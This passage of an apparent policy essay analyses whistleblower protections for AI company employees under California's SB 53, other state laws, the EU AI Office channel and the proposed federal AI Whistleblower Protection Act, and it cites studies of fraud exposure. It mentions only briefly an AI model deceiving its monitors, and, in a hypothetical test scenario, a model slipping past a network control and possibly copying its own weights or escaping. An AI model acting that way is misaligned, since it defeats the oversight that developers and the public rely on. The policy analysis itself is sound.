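California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It bans retaliation by any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

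In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the law's threshold, so it should now count as large too. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold, but their status also depends on how much computing power they have used, which companies seldom publish.

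SB 53's protections depend on how many operations a company uses to train a model, which is an awkward basis for employees' rights. A company with an efficient training method could use fewer operations to build an equally dangerous model, and its staff would have no protection under the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover.

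### What any employee may report

SB 53 turned several voluntary promises into legal duties, so employees can now report violations under section 1102.5. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

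Any employee, whatever their job, may report a suspected breach of these duties. LawAI considers this the first legal protection for employees who correct a company's statements about its safety framework, though it covers only reports to the authorities or the company itself.

An outside AI watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a new coding model in breach of its own safety commitments, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An employee with the same suspicion could have taken internal test records to the attorney general, which would have been much better evidence.

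But as with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer can change what counts as a breach by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What only covered employees may report

Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct. This protection covers only a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

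The definition of catastrophic risk has three parts, and a warning must satisfy all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, it must carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

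These conditions exclude many cases. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far below the threshold. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. Hundreds of deaths caused by the same model wouldn't count either if they occurred in separate incidents. The definition also exempts lawful federal government activity, so it wouldn't cover a warning about a lawful military use.

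"Material" is also hard to apply to unlikely disasters. If a researcher sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. The researcher can't tell from the text whether a 1% chance is material, and might find out only by being fired and going to court.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger that lies entirely in the future. The prediction does not have to come true, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it describes SB 53 as protecting people only after harm has occurred, apart from those who accurately predict a catastrophe. Most of the listed critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that list determines which jobs make someone a covered employee, not what the employee may report.

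### The September 2025 amendments

Early drafts of California's SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill with narrower wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes since the committee last approved the bill. The bill had dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million. Instead of publishing assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, developers would send summaries to the state confidentially.

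The committee attributed the changes to the concerns of opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic supported the bill. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office wouldn't name the people involved. Three months before the changes, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

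### Two readings of "covered employee"

LawAI shows that reasonable readings of SB 53's whistleblower section could differ widely on which employees it covers. The section defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to model weights that leads to loss of property. A broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, because they help address that risk, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

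Korbak would have a strong argument that his job at OpenAI qualified, because he studied whether developers can monitor their models, and a model that deceives its monitors can be a critical safety incident. Someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would have a much weaker argument.

Supporters see the limit as a reasonable compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that wider protection would let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that developers worried about trade secrets. LawAI adds that people responsible for serious incidents are well placed to judge the risks. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch call the rights "unprecedented" and think a good lawyer could argue that they extend to certain contractors.

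Critics reply that the people who notice a problem often have jobs the law doesn't cover. Luskin lists contractors, consultants and outside auditors among the well-qualified people it leaves out. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, said the final version protected "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the public. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing the reports on. Gandhi's concern about misuse is more reasonable, since an employee who expects to be fired could file a complaint to gain protection. But the requirement of reasonable cause already addresses this, and would work equally well for engineers outside the safety team.

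### The anonymous channel and reports to the board

Large frontier developers must let covered employees anonymously report dangers and breaches of SB 53 within the company. The person who made the report gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

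The duty to tell directors may be the most useful part of SB 53. OpenAI's policy offers no direct route to the board's safety committee, but the law requires the company to tell its directors at least once a quarter about reports that meet SB 53's terms. An executive who overrules a safety researcher must therefore expect the board to hear about it. Directors have no duty to act, though, and a launch can happen well before they are told.

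LawAI found other weaknesses. The company doesn't have to put anyone independent in charge of the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from working out who sent a report, which is easier when few people may use the channel. Employees may use the channel if they have a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone sincere but careless could follow the procedure, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

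LawAI also complains that reports to the state carry no guarantee of confidentiality. This seems too pessimistic about the attorney general's hotline, which covered employees may use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an older law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

### A $10,000 penalty and the private lawsuits

A developer that retaliates faces a state penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that amount in about ten and a half minutes. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches such as false statements and missing reports, but not to retaliation.

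Private lawsuits are a more serious threat to employers than the state penalty. Lawyers disagree about which remedies SB 53 offers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* says covered employees can claim damages, but the law's text mentions only legal fees and court orders. Luskin expects further litigation on this question. SB 53's remedies add to those in other laws, so someone dismissed for reporting a violation could also sue for damages under section 1102.5. A covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law is in a weaker position. Damages could be large in this industry. If a dismissed engineer lost $2 million in unvested shares, that loss alone would be 200 times the state penalty.

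A court order may help an employee even more, because it can come quickly. An employee can ask for temporary relief by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 also puts the same heavy burden of proof on employers as section 1102.5 does.

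Many employees sign agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits these agreements, so evidence from a case may never become public. Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from forcing claims brought under it into arbitration, which is another reason for an employee of a listed company to use that law where the facts fit.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

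New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. LawAI says it covers contractors and significant harm to even one person. An AI engineer in New York therefore has broader protection than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

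Since 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Employees in the state therefore don't depend on SB 315, its 2026 law on frontier AI, for this protection.

American insiders can also report to the European Union, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models and opened a whistleblowing channel in late 2025. Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might use it if no US agency has the expertise to handle their concerns. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, so evidence from a California office can be relevant. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, also protects contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go public. But the directive would be much harder to enforce against a dismissal in San Francisco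 than one in Dublin, so for an American employee the channel is mainly a place to send information.

SB 53 may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Section 1102.5 would remain in force, but without SB 53's duties, employees would have few AI safety violations to report under it.

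### Which disclosures remain unprotected

| What a California employee reports to the state | Who has protection |
|---|---|
| A suspected breach of any law, including SB 53 | Any employee with reasonable cause |
| A lawful danger that meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Covered employees with reasonable cause |
| A lawful danger below that threshold | Nobody under either statute |

Neither statute protects an employee who gives the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator, or posts it online, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have ignored it. The employer can fire the employee for breach of confidentiality and may also be able to sue. Reports to Congress may not be protected either, because SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that it clearly includes legislators.

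SB 53 doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators such as METR, even if they warn a regulator. Ganz and Koch say that legislators cut protections for evaluators from the bill at the last minute, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from reporting what they find.

The law protects people least when they go to the press, even though press reports led OpenAI to change its exit terms and Meta to change its chatbot rules. The need to protect dangerous secrets, such as how to build a weapon, doesn't justify weaker protection for people who share documents that contain no such secrets, like an employment contract.

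### How people have used these laws so far

The clearest use of existing law is Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX, filed in California on 9 June 2026. Kim is an engineer who helped develop the chatbot Grok. He claims that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he is seeking damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. The companies did not immediately comment.

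SB 53 wasn't in force when Kim lost his job, so he has to connect his concerns to other laws. His complaint argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), he cites areas of law such as consumer protection, unfair business practices and weapons. xAI can reply that he predicted violations rather than reported them. If Kim wins on this point, section 1102.5 will protect many more safety warnings than its wording suggests, including some from people SB 53 leaves out.

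No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53's own whistleblower provisions has publicly surfaced so far. Employees may have made reports to the attorney general, since those are confidential. They may also doubt that reporting is worth the trouble. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The respondents may not be typical, and California's attorney general has since announced plans to hire an AI expert.

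Even an official who understands a warning may lack the power to act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. But on 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging deception and practices that endanger the public enough to be a "public nuisance". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes a case that draws on OpenAI's own published reports, and mentions no whistleblower. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, a future insider's warning about dangerous but otherwise lawful conduct could lead to a court order.

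Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, with names and company secrets removed. Outsiders should then be able to learn whether anyone has used the new channel.

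## Proposed federal protections for AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 as S. 1792, would give employees across the country a broader right to report dangers that break no law than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 protects an engineer who reports such a danger to the state only if both the job and the danger fit its definitions. Bullock and Arnold trace the federal bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which convinced some lawmakers that existing law had gaps. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

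### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it would apply to a ten-person start-up as well as to OpenAI. They could report:

- any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
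- any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- any "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

The bill calls the first two "AI violations", although the second doesn't have to break any law. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign espionage at OpenAI would be a good example of the third.

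The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees. A federal appeals court explained it in 2010 in the case of Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who lost her job after saying publicly that her force was too small to keep people safe. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A researcher who reports that a particular safeguard failed in a particular test has a good chance of meeting this standard, but someone who reports only that AI could kill everyone by 2030 probably doesn't, however serious the harm would be.

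Employees whose reports turn out to be wrong could still be protected. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says they need only act in good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, which a sincere but careless employee might not have.

The bill protects reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not mention journalists, outside evaluators or the public.

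### From a complaint to a jury

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

S. 1792 borrows its procedure from a law that protects airline workers, and it puts the same heavy burden of proof on employers as California's general whistleblower law. Employees would have up to six years to sue, but they would first have to file a complaint within the airline law's 90-day limit. For most employees, the 90-day deadline would matter more.

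An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company couldn't force the dispute into arbitration first. That would give employees of private companies a protection that Sarbanes-Oxley already gives employees of listed ones.

The bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress normally adds them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. A narrower proposal, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips, under a scheme modelled on the SEC's (Mainoo and Mukhi, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026). The proposed scheme can work because export law already exists and smugglers can be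 fined.

### From committee to the defence bill

Grassley's five original co-sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Schatz had led the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 about its exit agreements. Coons argued that technology companies know far more than regulators about the risks of their products (Senator Coons's office, 2025). The California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House, according to MeriTalk.

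The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. In the letter, which Senator Grassley's office publicised, they argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". A year later, the bill tracker Legisletter still listed the referral as the latest action (*S. 1792*, 2026).

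More than 30 senators from both parties belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, so a lack of support from one party doesn't explain why the bill hasn't passed. But a bill can have broad support without being any legislator's first priority, and most bills never get out of committee.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists it as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later. Senators filed more than 230 amendments that day, so filing one did not make a vote likely.

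*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. There is no public sign that the Senate has voted on the whistleblower amendment. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, and negotiators could still include the protections in the final text. If they don't, S. 1792 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

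The bill has therefore had no legal effect on AI companies. It would count as a level 4 response to the OpenAI scandal only if Congress passed it.

### Other federal proposals

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the recipients of reports, the procedure, the remedies and the ban on waivers. It differs mainly in what employees may report.

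| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal law on AI | Protected | Protected |
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected if the company fails to respond appropriately | Possibly protected, through a reference to the law for federal employees |
| Security lapse that could lead to theft | Protected | No separate protection |
| State AI laws | Left in place | Blocks laws specifically regulating model development for three years |

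The draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law and doesn't directly cover dangers that break no law. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the code that governs federal employees. Those paragraphs cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, regardless of how the employer responded. They also cover breaches of any law and refusals to obey illegal orders. If courts apply them to private companies, the draft could protect more warnings than S. 1792. A company would argue that the paragraphs describe disclosures by government employees, which its own staff can't make. One more sentence in the draft would settle the question, and employees shouldn't have to risk their careers on how a court would answer it.

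The draft would also impose federal transparency and outside audit requirements on frontier developers, so their employees would have more violations to report. In exchange, it would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. That ban could cover much of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would remain in force because it applies to every industry.

Three later proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would affect whistleblowers even without any clause on retaliation. Transformer reported in December 2026 that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so if S. 1792 also passed, an employee could report an unapproved release as a breach of federal law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside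 AI companies. A worried researcher could talk to a federal official on site, and S. 1792 would probably protect the conversation.

### A warning before an incident

Sayidali and colleagues test the bill against a case based on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They imagine that an employee saw the risk beforehand and warned the government. In their invented scenario, an engineer in San Francisco is testing a new model's hacking skills in a sealed environment, and the model gets past a network control in 3 of 20 trials. The company plans to run a bigger test on Monday without fixing the problem. The engineer warns a federal agency on Friday, and the company fires the engineer a week later.

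Under current law the engineer would have little protection. The federal laws on fraud would help only if the company had misled investors, and the company would argue that the law on defence contractors doesn't apply because the test had nothing to do with its military contract. California's general law protects only reports of suspected violations, and a bad test setup isn't illegal in itself. The engineer could use that law if the company had promised in its published safety framework to fix such faults before further testing, since breaking that promise would violate SB 53.

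The engineer probably counts as a covered employee under SB 53, but a break-in at one company probably wouldn't reach that law's threshold for catastrophic harm. An engineer doing the same work in New York or Illinois would have a much better claim under those states' general laws.

S. 1792 would improve the engineer's position in California. The danger is specific because the engineer can point to three failures and a date. The company would probably argue that a break-in threatens property, not public safety. The engineer could answer that a model that can escape could reach a hospital or a power company.

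The words "failure to appropriately respond" are a bigger problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that no other federal whistleblower law contains them and that the bill doesn't define them. A company could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial. In this case the engineer knows the company plans to run the test without a fix, which is good evidence of a failure. But if the engineer had discovered the fault on Friday and told the agency immediately, the company would have had no chance to respond, and the bill, read literally, might not protect that warning. It might not even protect the first report to a supervisor, since the engineer would be reporting a danger and not a failure to deal with it. Courts might well reject such a strange result, but removing the phrase would avoid the question.

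The engineer might be better protected by describing the fault as a security vulnerability. If the model could copy its own weights to an outside server, someone else could acquire them, and the bill protects reports of such vulnerabilities regardless of how the company responded. An employee who warns that the model might attack someone could therefore have weaker protection than one who reports that outsiders could obtain its weights.

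The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models and would understand the engineer's report, but it isn't a regulator or a law enforcement agency. The engineer would be safer going to the FBI or a member of Congress, though they might understand the report less well.

### The same warning to a reporter

If the engineer gives the same test results to a reporter on Friday, S. 1792 would not protect the engineer. The company could fire the engineer for breaching confidentiality, even if the story appeared in time to stop Monday's test.

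| Who receives the warning | California engineer today | Under S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | Protected if the engineer suspects a violation, or if the danger meets SB 53's threshold | Protected, subject to the dispute over the company's response |
| A federal law enforcement agency | The same | The same |
| A member of Congress | Doubtful | Protected, subject to the same dispute |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Not protected |
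| A reporter | Not protected | Not protected |

The bill would therefore have done little for Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR. It also wouldn't have banned the exit agreements that inspired it, because it prevents companies from using contracts to take away the rights it creates, and those rights don't include public criticism. Under S. 1792, OpenAI could still have asked Daniel Kokotajlo to promise never to criticize the company, as long as he remained free to talk to the government.

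Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure in three situations: when earlier reports have had no effect, when a serious danger is imminent, or when using official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Their proposal resembles European law and the last demand of the 2024 "right to warn" letter.

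They call a direct right to go public unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have something close to it. Chambers had given her warning to The Washington Post, and she got her job back in 2011. The Whistleblower Protection Act can protect disclosures to the press unless the information is classified or another law specifically forbids its release. Congress has accepted such protection for police officers and air marshals but has yet to propose it for AI engineers. The government's information ultimately belongs to the public, whereas a company's trade secrets are private property. That is a reason to exclude trade secrets from the protection, but not to exclude every document about a danger.

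### Gaps that supporters want to close

The most detailed criticism of S. 1792 comes from people who want it to pass. Three of the four people who wrote the *Suggestions & Policy Analysis* also wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two works amount to one opinion.

The most important concern Sayidali and colleagues raise is about people who stay silent. S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had already made a protected report, but not from writing an agreement that appears to forbid such reports. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that broad agreements discourage reporting even when courts wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers makes the agreement itself a violation. The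 agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar clause in S. 1792 would have let the government act against some of OpenAI's exit agreements before anyone had defied them.

California's general whistleblower law already forbids policies that prevent employees from reporting violations, as LawAI noted in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). But this partial ban does not help employees warn about dangers that break no law.

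The bill also leaves out people whom the company doesn't pay. An evaluator may test a model under a partnership while a separate organisation pays their salary. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access under a written agreement. They note that the Labor Department read Sarbanes-Oxley narrowly after Congress passed it in 2002. Grassley and another senator complained that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. Evaluators would probably face the same kind of argument.

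The bill also doesn't say whether the double back pay it promises includes shares. Gitau and colleagues put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on employees' self-reported figures, with 44–57% of it in equity. If half were equity, an engineer on that pay who was out of work for a year would have lost about $278,500 in cash and the same in shares. A court that left out the shares would award about $557,000, only enough to replace what the engineer had lost, while one that included them would award over $1.1 million.

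Many foreign employees risk more than lost pay if they are fired, because their visas depend on their employer. S. 1792 doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. Their proposal deserves more attention, since a payment years later is little use to someone who has had to leave the country.

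They also suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, because the bill makes a company that retaliates compensate the employee but imposes no fine. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $200 million, or 20,000 times California's maximum penalty for retaliation. They propose prison terms for managers who retaliate. Prison terms seem harder to justify while the bill's central phrase remains undefined, since a manager could be prosecuted over what counts as an appropriate response.

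They also want courts to be able to protect employees while a case is under way. This may be less urgent, because the airline procedure that S. 1792 borrows already lets the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement after an initial finding in the employee's favour, though that can take months.

### Trade secrets, vague standards and opportunistic claims

Companies' usual objection about trade secrets has little force against reports to a regulator or the FBI, but more against reports to Congress. Under S. 1792, any of the 535 voting members could receive a company's secrets, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate. The bill does not require recipients to keep reports confidential. Adding this requirement would reassure companies without weakening the protection against retaliation.

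Employees also have reason to want clearer rules on trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret lawsuits when they confidentially tell the government about a suspected crime or other violation, but not when they warn about lawful dangers. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so a company might argue that disclosing a trade secret to support such a warning wasn't lawful. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the 2016 exception to every report that S. 1792 protects.

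Critics can fairly call the phrase "appropriately respond" vague. It could hurt companies, which can't tell which response will satisfy a court, and employees, who can't tell whether they are protected. The complaint is much weaker for "substantial and specific danger", because courts have applied that phrase for decades.

The bill is also very broad, covering any breach of federal law committed during the "use" of AI at almost any employer. If an accountant at a furniture company reports a tax error in a return that a chatbot helped prepare, the accountant might be able to claim double back pay as an AI whistleblower. Congress presumably didn't intend this. Limiting that part of the bill to breaches that the AI system caused or made worse would still protect whistleblowers in the cases that matter.

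Opportunistic claims are a risk here as they are under SB 53, and the requirement of a reasonable belief again removes the weakest ones. The risk would grow if Congress accepted a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Imagine that 1,000 employees each make one report a year, and that the company dismisses 4% of them annually for unrelated reasons. About ten of those 40 dismissals would fall within 90 days of a report by chance:

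1,000 × 0.04 × 90/365 ≈ 10.

The company could still rebut the presumption in each case with evidence of the real reason. That burden seems acceptable for a large developer with a personnel department, but heavier for a start-up.

### Whether anyone could act on a report

If an engineer were fired after warning an agency about an AI model, S. 1792 would require the Labor Department to investigate the dismissal but would not require anyone to investigate the model. The agency that received the warning would have no duty to reply, no deadline and no new power to stop a scheduled test.

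Federal oversight of frontier models is still largely voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". A company that ignores the request breaks no law, so officials have no power to act if an employee reports the refusal.

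Protection would still have some value. The FBI can investigate crimes, and members of Congress can question executives in public. S. 1792 would also protect reports made inside the company, where a manager can cancel a test without anyone's permission. That might be the most useful part of the bill for the engineer in the example, if the courts protect a first report.

But the limits are serious, as a variation on the earlier arithmetic of deterrence shows. Again the numbers are invented. Say there is an 80% chance that an employee notices a dangerous shortcut. If legal protection raises the chance of a report to the government from 25% to 50%, but officials can act on only 10% of reports, the chance of a useful response is

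0.80 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 4%.

If Congress instead leaves the chance of a report at 25% but creates a regulator able to act on half of them, the chance is

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 10%.

Doing both would raise it to 20%. A capable regulator might also increase reporting by itself, since fewer employees would think it pointless.

Advocacy groups seem to have made a similar judgement. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about the AI legislation under negotiation. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They mentioned whistleblower protections only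 among "other important measures" that deserve attention.

At least six of the organisations had also signed the 2025 letter supporting S. 1792, and one of the five individuals was Kokotajlo, so they hadn't turned against the idea. Asking first for a regulator with the power to act makes sense, but a short bill that both parties already support may be easier to pass than a new system of regulation. If the larger effort fails, omitting the bill from the list could leave employees with nothing.

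## Statistical studies of whistleblowers and the press in other industries

Invented probabilities can show why a capable regulator might matter more than legal protection, but testing this takes data. Frontier developers can't provide enough, because there are only half a dozen of them and one unusual chief executive could outweigh the effect of any law. Researchers who study other industries can compare hundreds of frauds or thousands of workplaces. Sometimes a court ruling or the closure of a newspaper also changes conditions for some companies but not others, which is close to an experiment.

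### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who first set off the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press called the whistleblower.

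Of the frauds that companies did not expose themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the fines and settlements that followed, journalists' share rose to 24%, so they seem to matter most in the biggest frauds.

The study's best-known comparison, between healthcare and other industries, concerns rewards for whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers, and healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between industries, though healthcare might still be unusual in some way they didn't measure.

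*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a stronger design. It uses appeals court rulings that made whistleblowing under the same act more profitable. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so the incentive changed in some places and not others. Higher incentives led to more lawsuits and longer investigations, and the government joined a larger share of the suits. If the money had mainly attracted frivolous claims, that share should have fallen.

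Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect. This is only weak evidence that a ban on retaliation is not enough. The data end two years after Congress passed the act, and employees exposed at most about 37 of the frauds in the whole sample, too few to reveal a modest change. A large change would have been easier to see. The share of frauds exposed by auditors, for example, rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

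Employees suffered serious consequences for speaking up, whether or not they were protected. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged dismissal, a forced resignation or a significant change in duties. The study can't measure how many frauds the fear of exposure prevented, because it includes only frauds that came to light.

### What companies do after a complaint

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) examines whether whistleblowing prevents misconduct. The data came from government records of retaliation cases between 2003 and 2010, according to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*. Wilde compared companies that faced whistleblower allegations with similar companies that didn't. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies,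 and the difference lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. The falls were statistically significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large.

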